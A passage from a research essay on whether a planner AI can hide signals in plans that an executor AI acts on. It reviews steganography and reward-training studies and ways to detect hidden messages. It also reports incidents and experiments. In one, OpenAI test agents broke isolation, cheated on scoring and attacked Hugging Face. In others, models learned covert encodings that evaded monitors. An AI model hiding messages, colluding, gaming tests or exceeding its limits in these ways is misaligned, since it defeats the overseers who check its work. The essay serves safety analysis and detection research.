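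An evaluator that could read the planner's private reasoning might catch it preparing the message. In the safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that models of this class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when instructed to, although it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text. A later OpenAI system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as better at such evasion in some tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect such monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. They base this on how well models perform without written reasoning and how far models can control what they write in it, and they call both indicators imperfect.

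Karpov also used only prompts, so his tests could miss abilities that appear only with training. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) deliberately trained a code into five open-weight models, fine-tuning them to hide 32-bit secrets until more than half of the test texts carried every bit correctly.

### Reading is a separate skill

Many studies count a transmission as successful if the decoder's answer matches the message the encoder received. If they do not match, the encoder may have failed to encode the message in the text, or the decoder may have failed to read it. To distinguish these failures, Tailor and colleagues added a program that has access to the intended message and checks whether fixed procedures can reconstruct it from the text.

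In one test, three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) each wrote 400 texts with each of six codes, for a total of 7,200. The secret messages were phrases of up to four words and twenty characters. Each model was then given the code and tried to decode its own texts. Gemini recovered 2,140 of its 2,400 messages, Claude 1,411 and GPT 1,270.

In 168 texts, the program reconstructed a message that the decoder had missed. In another 946 cases, about a fifth of all successful recoveries, the decoder returned the right message but the program could not find it in the text. The program recognised only certain patterns, so the message may still have been there.

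Tailor and colleagues found many more messages when they searched for more patterns. Some codes specified how to transform the message but not where to put the result, and Gemini often put it in features of the words that the instructions did not mention. After adding six procedures to search for such patterns, the researchers reconstructed messages from another 706 texts, 675 of them by Gemini. The share of Gemini's texts with a confirmed message rose from 43% to 71%, which moved it from last place to first. The new procedures found nothing when the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated messages, so chance matches are an unlikely explanation. The researchers had missed the 706 texts with their first program even though they knew both the message and the code, neither of which an evaluator would know.

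The clearest evidence that reading hidden messages is a separate skill from writing them comes from tests in which different models decoded the same texts. On 158 texts that used one of the unexpected patterns, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts, so it may have benefited from familiarity with its own habits as well as from greater skill. A model acting as both planner and executor would also have the advantage of familiarity.

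Gemini succeeded, but its texts were often stilted. A monitor without the code scored each text from 0 to 10 for suspiciousness. When the researchers compared these texts with Gemini's ordinary answers to the same questions, the text with the hidden message scored higher in about 98% of pairs, counting ties as half. For another of Gemini's unexpected patterns, the figure was only 72%. A high recovery rate is therefore not evidence that an evaluator would have approved the text.

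Tailor and colleagues then examined where the two weaker decoders went wrong. A decoder must first extract the right symbols from the text, then turn them back into a message. They gave the decoders different amounts of help with 72 of Gemini's texts.

| What the decoder received | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The text and the original code | 5 of 72 | 16 of 72 |
| The text, with instructions for finding the symbols | 57 of 72 | 30 of 72 |
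| The correct symbols | 56 of 72 | 72 of 72 |

The last row required an exact match, while the first two ignored differences in spacing and punctuation. GPT always succeeded once it had the correct symbols, so nearly all its errors came from extracting them. Even when told the procedure and the location, it listed the symbols correctly for only 29 texts, and Claude for 31. Claude also made some mistakes in the second stage.

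An executor that knows the code may therefore still fail to read a message if it miscounts or loses its place in the text and extracts the wrong symbols. Claude was better than GPT at extracting symbols from one kind of pattern and worse with another, so one executor might read a planner's message that a replacement of similar general ability would miss.

### Guessing at a plausible message

A decoder can also return the right message without reading it accurately. Tailor and colleagues tested for this by editing texts that Gemini had already decoded correctly. Some edits changed the wording but kept the hidden message, while others replaced the whole message or changed a single character in it. The researchers checked that each edited text carried the intended message.

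Gemini handled the large changes well. It returned the original message after 59 of the 60 edits that preserved it, and the new message after 48 of 49 full replacements. But in 58 tests with a one-character change, it returned the altered message only 4 times. In 44 cases it gave the original message, which was no longer in the text, and in the other 10 it gave something else.

Gemini's individual answers suggest that it was correcting what looked like spelling mistakes. When the researchers changed "media molds us" to "meeia molds us", Gemini still answered "media molds us". When they changed "ocean trash" to "pcean trash", it answered "pecan trash". But when they changed "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", which also consists of real words, it returned the new phrase. Exceptions included a few nonsense spellings that Gemini reported faithfully. The researchers could not tell from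 the experiment whether Gemini made the corrections while extracting the symbols or afterwards.

The full replacements show that Gemini was not ignoring the hidden content. It seems to have read enough to narrow down the possibilities and then produced a phrase that made sense. Such guessing is easier when messages are predictable. Tailor and colleagues drew theirs from 412 distinct phrases, so a reader with the whole list would need fewer than 9 bits to pick one. The decoder did not have the list, but it did have the information that the message was a short phrase.

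Guessing of this kind could help or hinder an executor. If one letter of the contractor's name in the archive plan were wrong, an executor with a list of contractors could probably still identify the right one. It could not correct an arbitrary number this way. It might also confuse two contractors with similar names and confidently act on a message the planner never sent.

In some apparent successes, the message is written in plain words that an evaluator could also read. When the study was extended to six models and eight codes, Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 9% of its messages, but roughly three-quarters of those recovered appeared in the text this way.

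### From messages to plans

There is no known test in which a planner hides a signal in a real plan and an executor with the code carries the plan out, but suitable test beds exist. *PEAR* (2025) describes a benchmark in which a planner divides a task into steps and an executor carries them out with software tools. It covers only injection attacks, in which someone plants instructions in material that the system reads. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether agents follow even the plans they state openly. In one set-up, a planner hands its plan to a general-purpose executor that is not forced to follow it. Such an executor might fail to act on a hidden preference, just as it might fail to follow an open instruction.

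The evidence about plans therefore has to come from tests on messages. The test closest to the archive plan is in the extended study by Tailor and colleagues, where the encoder conveys four bits by making four choices between words of similar meaning. Gemini recovered all 400 of its messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 99% and GPT-5.4-mini 76%, whereas random guessing would succeed one time in sixteen. Each model also served as its own monitor, and all three tended to rate the texts with hidden messages as less suspicious than ordinary answers. Gemini's average score was 0.47 out of 10 for the texts with hidden messages and 2.47 for the ordinary ones, though the two groups answered different questions, which may account for some of the difference. Four bits are enough for a trigger that selects one of sixteen prepared behaviours, and even small models could send that much without raising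 suspicion.

Longer messages would be harder to fit into a plan. Several of the codes in these studies use one or two sentences for each symbol. With the most demanding code, GPT-5.4-mini wrote too few sentences in 337 of 400 texts. If each of the archive plan's ten steps is one sentence, a code with one symbol per sentence could carry at most ten symbols. Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer than half of Karpov's numbers right with messages of that length. The encoders could also choose freely what to say about coffee or remote work, whereas a planner has to describe steps that will succeed.

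The codes in both studies relied on wording or layout, so they provide no direct evidence about messages encoded in a plan's content, such as its choice of copying tool or the order of its steps. Content choices may be easier to extract, which is the stage at which the weaker decoders mostly failed, because a tool's name is plainly visible in the plan. To interpret the choice, however, the executor would need a list of the tools the planner could have named and the meaning of each. For the order of five steps, it would have to match the order in the plan to one of 120 possibilities. GPT made no errors in interpreting symbols when it had the correct ones, which suggests that this second stage is manageable, but converting letters and numbers by a standard rule is a more familiar task than interpreting content choices.

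An executor in real use would also have less guidance than these decoders. Tailor and colleagues told each decoder that the text contained a message, gave it the code and described the kind of phrase to expect. They also used only texts whose writers had tried to hide something, so the results do not show how often a decoder would find a message in a text whose writer had hidden nothing. A model that tends to settle on a plausible phrase might find one fairly often, which would add to the accidental triggers that a short code already risks.

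In all these tests, the decoder only had to write down the message. An executor would have to remember it while carrying out other steps, then apply it when two nearly equal offers arrived, perhaps days later. Researchers could use the benchmark in *PEAR* to measure how much memory matters, because it has settings in which the planner and executor share a memory, keep separate ones or have none.

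In a direct test, an executor would carry out a job such as the archive move, and researchers would record which contractor it chose whenever two offers were equal. They would repeat the job with an honest plan to learn which contractors the executor prefers without a hidden message. They would also run it with a sentinel, an equally capable model that doesn't have the code, in place of the executor. They could then score the result with the steganographic gap of Anwar and colleagues, which measures how much more the executor gains from the plan than the sentinel does.

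## Why an executor would share the planner's code and act on it

In most of the tests described so far, researchers gave two models the same code and asked them to use it. A planner and an executor working for a company would have to arrive at a common code some other way. The executor in the archive example would also need a reason to favour the contractor, because it has written instructions to take the best offer.

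The code and the motive can exist separately. For example, an executor might be willing to help the planner but not know that the plan contains a message.

### Copies of one model

The open agency design allows the same model to be both planner and executor. The executor will then share any association the planner has learned between a phrase and an idea. This may partly explain why Gemini read its own hidden messages much better than other models did in the tests by Tailor and colleagues.

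However, a copy of the planner shares its habits but not all its information. The planner chooses its signal while thinking about the archive job, and the executor sees only the finished plan. Suppose the planner puts the labelling step first to mean "favour Hartwell". If a copy tried to work out what it would have meant by putting labelling first, it would probably conclude that the order meant nothing, because some step has to come first.

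A signal is easier to guess if it resembles its meaning. The planner might describe one contractor's kind of work a little more warmly than another's, and the executor might then favor that contractor when the offers arrive. But other models, perhaps including the evaluator, would probably make the same association. An arbitrary signal is harder for outsiders to read, but it is also harder for the planner and executor to establish without an agreement. Being copies of the same model helps them only with associations that are strong in that model and weak in others, and using the same model as the evaluator would remove some of that advantage.

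### Training on the final outcome

Training can create a code without the planner and executor agreeing on one. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. If developers reward a planner and an executor together when a job goes well, training can strengthen both a feature of the plans and the executor's response to it, even if the feature meant nothing at the start.

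*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a two-step task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first read a fictional loan application and summarised the relevant factors without recommending a decision. It then read only its own summary and accepted or rejected the application. The summary was equivalent to a plan, and the model in the second step was equivalent to an executor. A fixed copy of the same model acted as the monitor, penalising summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

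The researchers built the data so that nationality was useful. The "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's finances, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, gave the correct answer only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one, so a model that relied on finances alone could expect to score

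0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A higher average required information about nationality, which the second step could get only from the summary. One bit was enough.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above this level, while the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. Swapping only the nationalities in the applications made the model's performance fall sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting its decisions.

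The model passed on applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the model described her finances favourably. When she was listed as English, it warned that she had very little disposable income and suggested checking her employment history. In other cases, the model made a sound application look weak by noting that it lacked information the form never asked for, such as a credit history.

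A gloomy summary can influence any reader, so this was not necessarily a private code. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its decisions with those of the trained model. Their measure was

(*R*<sub>trained</sub> − *R*<sub>untrained</sub>) / *R*<sub>trained</sub>

where *R* is the average reward each reader earned. Early in training the difference was small. The summaries were exploiting the way the model already responded to tone, and a reader needed no special knowledge to be swayed. Later the trained reader pulled ahead, as the summaries became better suited to it and less useful to the untrained one. By then the two steps had developed something closer to a code of their own.

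A gap of this kind can also arise without a hidden signal. In a version of the experiment where nationality had no effect on decisions, the trained reader still had an advantage of about 50%, because it had learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries. The swapped nationalities are therefore essential to the evidence. Anwar and colleagues later applied their measure, the steganographic gap, to the same task.

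An accident in the experiment suggests that a pair could develop a hidden signal even if nobody punished them for communicating openly. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training, and that this habit limited what it tried.

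In earlier experiments, researchers usually suggested the scheme to the model. The 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues relied instead on optimisation pressure, and its models came to hide about 4.6 bits. Farquhar and colleagues note that it used several agents and an unusual mixture of reinforcement learning and supervised training, and they believe their own study was the first demonstration in a standard reinforcement-learning set-up. Together the two studies make it plausible that training can produce a code nobody asked for, though the messages were very short.

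### Rewarding the plan separately from its result

Farquhar and colleagues also found that they could prevent the signal without detecting it. They kept the same model, data and rewards, and changed only which rewards affected the summary step. If *r*₁ is the monitor's score for the summary and *r*₂ is the reward for the final decision, the two methods credit the summary as follows:

| Training method | Credit for the summary | Effect of swapping nationalities |
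|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | *r*₁ + *r*₂ | Performance fell sharply |
| MONA | *r*₁ | Almost none |

With MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. It may still have written some slanted summaries by chance, but it got no extra reward for them, so training did not reinforce them.

In a longer job, a planner trained only on immediate rewards might learn nothing about planning ahead. To address this, an overseer estimates how useful each action will be later and adds that estimate, the "non-myopic approval" in the method's name, to the immediate reward. A planner trained this way would be rewarded for a plan that the evaluator expects to work, and the executor's later results would not change that reward.

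This conflicts with Drexler's remedy for persuasive advisers, which is to score a plan by its result after approval. Under that rule, a planner can still gain from a hidden hint, and the loan experiment shows how such a hint can develop. MONA, by contrast, leaves a model with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A company might reasonably prefer that risk, since a misleading argument is visible in the plan, but it would still need evaluators who are hard to mislead.

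A planner can still pass hidden signals when a separate, fixed executor tries out each plan and the planner is rewarded based on the result. The fixed executor never learns, so it can't develop a code with the planner, but the planner can adapt to the executor's existing habits. In the loan task, the model again learned to express nationality through tone, and the fixed decision maker responded to the tone. The approval therefore has to come from someone's judgement of the plan, without using the outcome.

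Because of that restriction, a planner trained for approval will not discover good strategies that its overseers can't recognise in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. The method also removes only one source of the problem, since a planner that already preferred a contractor for some other reason could still try to signal that preference.

The loan task was also unusually favourable to a code because the same bit was useful in every application and the model received a clear reward immediately after using it. In the archive example, a preference for one contractor would have to improve the measured results over many jobs before training reinforced it. If that contractor were no better than the others, outcome-based training would not particularly favour this signal. It might more readily produce hints that help with the job, such as which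 files are likely to cause trouble.

### Models with a common ancestor

A developer may train the planner and executor separately from the same earlier model. Both would keep some of that model's associations, so each might interpret the other's habits more easily than those of an unrelated model. Further training could weaken this advantage. An executor from a different developer would start with less of it, which is one reason to consider an executor's origin when choosing a safeguard.

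Common ancestry could matter more if a company trains its new executors on old plans. The executors could then pick up the planner's habits through many small changes to their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If the training data also included records of what earlier executors did, the new ones could learn which actions usually followed which features of a plan.

When an executor reads a plan at work, unlike in training, its weights stay fixed, it sees the pattern only once, and no training signal corrects it if it misreads the meaning. Influence through training data is therefore weak evidence that an executor could understand a new signal in a single plan. It is more relevant to how a code might begin, because an executor that had learned a code during training could apply it to later plans.

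### Why the executor might follow the signal

In the loan experiment, the training that taught the decision maker to interpret the summary's tone also taught it to act on that tone, so it needed no separate motive. An executor trained in the same way might favour a contractor out of habit, without sharing an aim with the planner or intending to deceive anyone.

An executor without such training would need a reason to act on the signal. It might follow any instruction it found, including a hidden one, share the planner's aim, or expect the planner to return the favour later. If none of these applied in the archive example, the contractor would have nothing to offer the executor, and the executor would have a reason to follow only the company's open instruction to take the best offer.

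The planner also takes a risk by sending the signal. Suppose it gains *G* if the executor cooperates, which happens with probability *p*, and loses *L* if the executor reports it, which happens with probability *q*. A planner that weighs consequences should send the signal only if

*pG* > *qL*

If exposure would harm the planner fifty times as much as one favoured contract would benefit it, signalling is worthwhile only if the executor is more than fifty times as likely to cooperate as to report. Reporting signals discourages a planner from trying again, whereas ignoring them does little to discourage it because the planner loses nothing.

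Drexler approaches collusion similarly. *Reframing Superintelligence* lists conditions that make it easier or harder, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the list, citing "elementary game theory" as its inspiration. He had in mind systems that answer questions and check one another's answers, but the conditions also apply to a planner and an executor.

| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it | One planner and one executor |
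|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Only two need to cooperate |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | The executor can ruin it alone |
| Similar systems | Diverse systems, some with opposing aims | Depends on the designers; copies are the worst case |
| Free communication | Limited channels | The plan is a narrow, one-way channel |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with limited visibility | Depends on whether the planner learns what happened |
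| Common knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Depends on what each knows about the other |

The number of participants is the most problematic condition for this design. Drexler relies on diverse critics, any one of whom might expose a deception. Each additional critic would make a conspiracy harder to maintain if approving the plan meant joining it, but critics who can't read a hidden signal approve the plan in good faith. A company could add twenty of them and still have only two colluders, the planner and the executor.

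Competing planners are more useful because a proposal that contains a signal may not be selected. If eight planners submit equally good proposals and one contains a signal, that one has a one-in-eight chance of being selected. The advantage shrinks if the planners are similar, and eight copies of one model might all put the same signal in their proposals. Drexler therefore treats the planners' diversity as a separate condition from their number.

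In an ordinary job, the limits on communication make it harder for the planner and executor to establish a shared code. The planner can't ask whether the executor understood, and the executor can't ask what an odd detail meant. They could establish more of a code over repeated jobs if the planner saw the results. It could try a signal, check which contractor the executor hired, and try a different signal next time. Drexler's remedy is to use fixed models that treat each problem separately and have no memory of earlier ones. That is harder to arrange in an open agency, where progress reports lead to revised plans, because a planner that writes the revisions has to know at least some of what the executor did.

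Drexler's last condition concerns what the participants know. If the planner doesn't know which model will carry out its plan, it can't estimate how likely that model is to cooperate or report. If the executor doesn't know who wrote the plan, it has less reason to expect anything in return for helping. Drexler suggests giving systems only the information relevant to their tasks and often leaving out their general circumstances. However, an executor that is given a plan can easily infer that the plan has an author.

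These conditions matter most for systems that choose whether to collude, and less when training has already built a code into both systems. The decision maker in the loan task didn't need to trust the summary writer or calculate the chance of exposure. Designers therefore have to consider how the pair was trained as well as what each would gain by cooperating.

### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

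Critics of Drexler's approach doubt that such arrangements would work against systems much more capable than their designers. If all the systems would do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, they have a reason to look for a way to cooperate, and may find one that the designers never considered. Even systems with different goals can gain by dividing the benefits, provided their goals are not exactly opposed. On this view, very capable systems could predict each other's reasoning well enough to cooperate without discussing it.

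*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* rejects the conclusion that such systems would *inevitably* collude. Drexler claims that designers can choose arrangements in which collusion is a losing strategy, even for self-interested systems. He accepts that some arrangements make collusion easy, so an example of two systems colluding would not refute his claim. A critic would have to show that no practical arrangement prevents collusion. Even if a safe arrangement exists, a particular company may not have built one.

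Copies make Drexler's case harder, because a planner that would cooperate in a copy's place might conclude that the copy would cooperate too. One reply is to count several copies as a single source of advice and never rely on one to check another. Limits on communication can also stop copies from coordinating on anything that requires new shared knowledge. For example, a copy of the planner may be willing to favour a contractor but not know which one the planner has in mind. In an open agency, however, the copy can learn this from the plan itself.

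A middle view in the discussion of the open agency model is that designers can avoid collusion, but only with large ensembles of systems and deliberate effort. As it stands, the handover from one planner to one executor meets these conditions poorly, because there is no ensemble at the point where the executor reads the plan, and many companies would find it efficient to use the same model for both roles. The disagreement about very capable systems is hard to settle with present evidence, but the conditions that Drexler himself lists give limited reassurance about this simple pair.

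### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI provides evidence about whether separate instances are willing to cooperate. In July 2026, the company was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

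About 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to pass by cheating. About 700 joined the attack to try to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part.

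The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they took part because they believed the research would be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One called it "altruistic" to leave behind information that it would never see. This willingness had limits. Recruiters looked for agents with little working time left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. One agent abandoned an experiment it had proposed itself because the risk to its own task seemed too high. A few agents also traded favours, each promising to look after the other's work.

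The agents developed something like a division between planners and executors. One agent took over another's research and assigned work to hundreds of others, although no person had put it in charge. During its active periods, it sent about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues checked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this one. An executor in an open agency might likewise follow a model's instructions to do more than the job people had given it.

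The evidence about codes is much weaker, because most of the messages were readable. They were English words and abbreviations run together, with labels marking each message as a question, an answer or a result. Most of the traffic by volume was files, which the agents generally compressed and converted into a standard text format that anyone can decode. The investigators recovered 4,489 of the 5,855 files they identified. Some agents later added cryptographic signatures, which proved who had sent a message but did not conceal its content. The exchange escaped notice mainly because of where it took place.

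Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein, a METR staff member who did not work on the report, saying the agents developed their own "dialect". The word fits the abbreviations, but an outsider who knew enough about the task could usually work them out. One of the first messages asked for ideas and said "no consumer", which meant that no other part of a program used a certain result. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood such messages immediately, even when the messages seemed to contain too little context. They suggest that the agents may have shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

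This is a small piece of evidence that copies can understand more from a text than other readers do. But a human expert who had spent hours on the same program might also have understood "no consumer", so the evidence doesn't show whether the copies understood it because they are similar models or because they had worked on similar tasks. A planner and an executor would also both know the job, but so would a well-informed evaluator.

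The agents' habits also show that similar models can arrive at the same convention without an agreement, but that one cannot rely on another to know it already. Two agents apparently invented the idea of a personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart. Nobody used the first mailbox. Minutes after creating the second, its inventor tried to leave a message in another agent's mailbox and found that the other agent had not made one. Mailboxes became common only after agents announced them openly and others copied the idea. A planner that expected its executor to guess a code might likewise find that the executor had not.

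The agents also sometimes had trouble cooperating after they set up rules for reserving shared files and vetoing one another's proposals. Some ignored the rules, and others overwrote work that another agent needed. One agent announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Another accidentally impersonated a different agent. These agents could ask questions and correct misunderstandings, which an executor with a single approved plan cannot do.

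The investigators might have missed subtler communication. They had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Some of the readable messages on the board could also have had a second meaning, though the agents had little need for one because they could already write to each other plainly.

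A separate group of OpenAI agents behaved similarly on an old German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts in which agents pooled answers to a timed research task and shared ways around their restrictions. These posts were also public. The analysis covers only what the agents wrote on the site, not their private reasoning, so it shows less about why they cooperated.

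Both incidents weaken the hope that large numbers alone will prevent collusion. Many of Drexler's other conditions favoured collusion among the agents on the OpenAI board. The agents were similar, could make progress even if some refused to help, and communicated freely and repeatedly despite the designers' attempt to limit communication.

The agents also had a common interest that the archive executor lacks. Most wanted a passing score, and a method that worked for one might work for all. They could explain this to newcomers, answer doubts and press reluctant agents to help. The archive plan's content choices carry far too little information to persuade an executor. Unless the planner can also use the plan's wording or communicate elsewhere, it needs an executor that is willing to cooperate before the plan arrives.

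## How to tell whether a plan carries a hidden signal

A company that suspects that its planner and executor share a code can look for evidence in the plan itself, as most steganography researchers do. It can also watch what the executor does after reading the plan.

### Comparing a plan with innocent ones

The classical test starts from a known distribution of innocent texts. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses. The text in front of the warden came either from an innocent source *C* or from a source *S* whose texts contain hidden messages. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two sources are:

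*D*(*C* ‖ *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*))

Here *C*(*x*) and *S*(*x*) are the probabilities that each source produces the text *x*. The result is the average evidence, in bits, that an innocent text gives for having come from *C* rather than *S*. A scheme is ε-secure if this number is below ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero, which means that the two sources produce any given text with the same probability.

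The planner in the square-root law example scans first 50% of the time, while honest planners do so 60% of the time. The relative entropy is only 0.029 bits for one such choice. An evaluator who knows both percentages, and thinks the two kinds of planner equally likely, will identify the planner correctly 55% of the time from that one choice. Relative entropy adds up over independent choices, so 100 of them give 2.9 bits, and the evaluator would then be right more than 80% of the time.

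Cachin's measure limits what any warden could detect, even one with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues define security by a game that allows for a warden's limits. The warden first draws as many innocent messages as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which is either the steganographic encoder or the ordinary channel, and he may choose the secrets that the encoder would have to hide. Finally he guesses which source he had. His advantage is

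|Pr(he guesses "encoder" when it is the encoder) − Pr(he guesses "encoder" when it is not)|

A scheme is secure if no warden with a set amount of time and a set number of queries can gain more than a tiny advantage in telling the two sources apart. The sources may therefore differ, as long as nobody could detect the difference in practice. Work on language models still uses both definitions, as in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024).

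Hopper and colleagues also count the time at which each bit is sent as part of a message, since two prisoners could communicate by timing alone. An evaluator could easily overlook a signal in the timing, because a plan's text does not show when the plan arrived.

Both definitions assume a reliable supply of innocent messages, and nobody has one for plans. The company could use its planner's old plans, but if the planner has always favoured Hartwell, those plans contain the signal too and make it look normal. Anwar and colleagues describe the same problem in models' written reasoning, where collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which examples are innocent. Examples from a different model are a poor substitute because ordinary text varies a lot between models and training methods. Archive moves are also rare, so a company may have few comparable plans, innocent or not.

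An evaluator who only compares texts can't detect a perfectly secure scheme, however many texts he collects. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives such schemes for sources whose output depends on only a limited stretch of what came before. The sender and receiver don't need a secret key if the message already looks like random noise. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) deals with how to convey the most information without changing the probabilities of ordinary text. The best method is to pair messages with texts so that their joint entropy is as low as possible. Even a less exact planner leaves almost nothing to measure if it uses a one-bit trigger only once.

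### Asking a model whether the text looks odd

A simpler approach is to ask another model whether the plan looks suspicious. This requires no collection of innocent plans to compare against, because the model applies its own standard for what is ordinary.

Judging a plan by whether it looks odd can miss hidden signals and flag harmless text. The slanted summaries in the loan experiment looked normal, and in tests by Tailor and colleagues, Gemini rated texts with short hidden messages as less suspicious than ordinary answers. OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote strange strings of words in its reasoning, and Anwar and colleagues reproduce an example that could be either an attempt at encoding or a quirk left over from training. In the archive plan, a judge would see nothing odd about putting the labelling step first, but it might well object to an honest planner's peculiar abbreviations.

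False alarms matter more when hidden signals are rare. Suppose one plan in a thousand contains a signal, and a judge catches 80% of those plans but also flags 2% of honest ones. Only about one in 26 flagged plans would contain a signal. The company could not identify that plan by reading the flagged ones again, because the judge's flags already come from reading them.

### Measuring what the executor gets from the plan

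Anwar and colleagues look for hidden messages in behaviour, because a useful message must eventually change what its receiver does. An auditor who can't read the message may still detect that change by comparing the receiver with a sentinel, an equally capable model that lacks the code needed to read the message. Here the auditor is the evaluator and the receiver is the executor, so the evaluator has to choose a test and run both the executor and the sentinel through it.

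The method begins with usable information, which is how much a text improves a reader's score on the chosen test:

*I* = *U*(with the text) − *U*(without the text)

*U* is the best average score that a reader of that kind can reach. Usable information depends on the reader's skill, unlike the information in a payload. An encrypted letter contains as much information as the plain version, but someone without the key can't use it. Similarly, a plan in French has no usable information for a reader who knows only English. *I* is never negative, because a reader can ignore a text that doesn't help. It can also grow when someone processes the text, for example by translating the French plan into English.

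The steganographic gap is the executor's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ = *I*<sub>rec</sub> − *I*<sub>sen</sub>

Here "rec" stands for the receiver and "sen" for the sentinel. Dividing by *I*<sub>rec</sub> gives the normalised gap:

Δ / *I*<sub>rec</sub> = 1 − *I*<sub>sen</sub> / *I*<sub>rec</sub>

When the executor gains from the text and the gap is positive, the normalised gap is the share of the executor's gain that the sentinel could not get.

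In the archive example, the company could show each model two equal offers, one of them from Hartwell, and count how often it picks Hartwell with and without the plan.

| Reader | Picks Hartwell without the plan | Picks Hartwell with the plan | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

The gap is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 1 − 5/40 = 0.875. Seven-eighths of the plan's effect on the executor therefore depends on something the sentinel could not use. The sentinel's 5 points might come from an open hint, such as a slightly warmer description of Hartwell's work.

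Comparing against the scores without the plan avoids attributing to the plan a bias the executor already had. If an executor picks Hartwell 85% of the time without the plan and 90% of the time with it, the plan accounts for only 5 percentage points of the 90%.

The example simplifies the definition. *U* is the best score a reader could reach, and a reader who knew that Hartwell was always the answer could score 100% without any plan. In a controlled study, researchers can avoid this by having the planner favour Hartwell in half the jobs and the rival in the other half, so that only the plan reveals which one the planner favours. A company with one real plan can't do this, but it can still apply the idea more loosely by comparing how the plan shifts the two models' choices.

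The company also has to repeat the trial, since an impartial model will sometimes pick Hartwell several times in a row. With 20 runs for each of the four percentages in the table, the typical chance error in the gap is about 20 points, so a gap of 35 points could be luck. With 100 runs for each, the error falls to about 9 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. If a weak signal moved the executor only from 50% to 55% and did not move the sentinel, the company would need about 1,600 runs for each percentage to make the gap twice the chance error.

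Classical methods usually find large payloads more easily, whereas the steganographic gap depends on how much the payload affects decisions. A single bit that decides who gets a contract can produce a large gap. A message that affects no decision produces no gap, however long it is. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a watermark, a pattern that a provider adds to a model's text to identify its source. A statistical detector could find the watermark, but the gap would be zero. The gap therefore suits a company worried about triggers, because it measures a message's effect rather than its length.

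The classical definition is a special case. Suppose the test is whether a text contains a hidden message, and half of the texts do, so guessing is right half the time. A receiver that always recognises texts made with its own code gains 50 percentage points over guessing. A sentinel with unlimited computing power gains 50 × TV points, where TV is the total variation distance, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far apart the distributions of texts with and without a message are. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − TV. For the single choice between scanning and labelling, TV is 0.1 and the normalised gap is 0.9. The gap reaches its maximum of 1 only when TV is 0, as in a perfectly secure scheme, where comparing texts cannot reveal the message.

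### How the measure performed

Anwar and colleagues judged that current models' steganographic abilities were too undeveloped for a good test, so they gave models codes to use. In one experiment, a model read whether each coin flip landed on the same side as the one before, reasoned through the sequence in writing, and said which side was up at the end. The researchers trained three versions of a small Qwen model. One reasoned in plain words, another replaced the names of the two sides with two code words, and a third used four code words, including those two.

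Each version then acted as the receiver of its own reasoning, and another version acted as the sentinel. Both had to answer immediately from the written reasoning, without working through the flips again.

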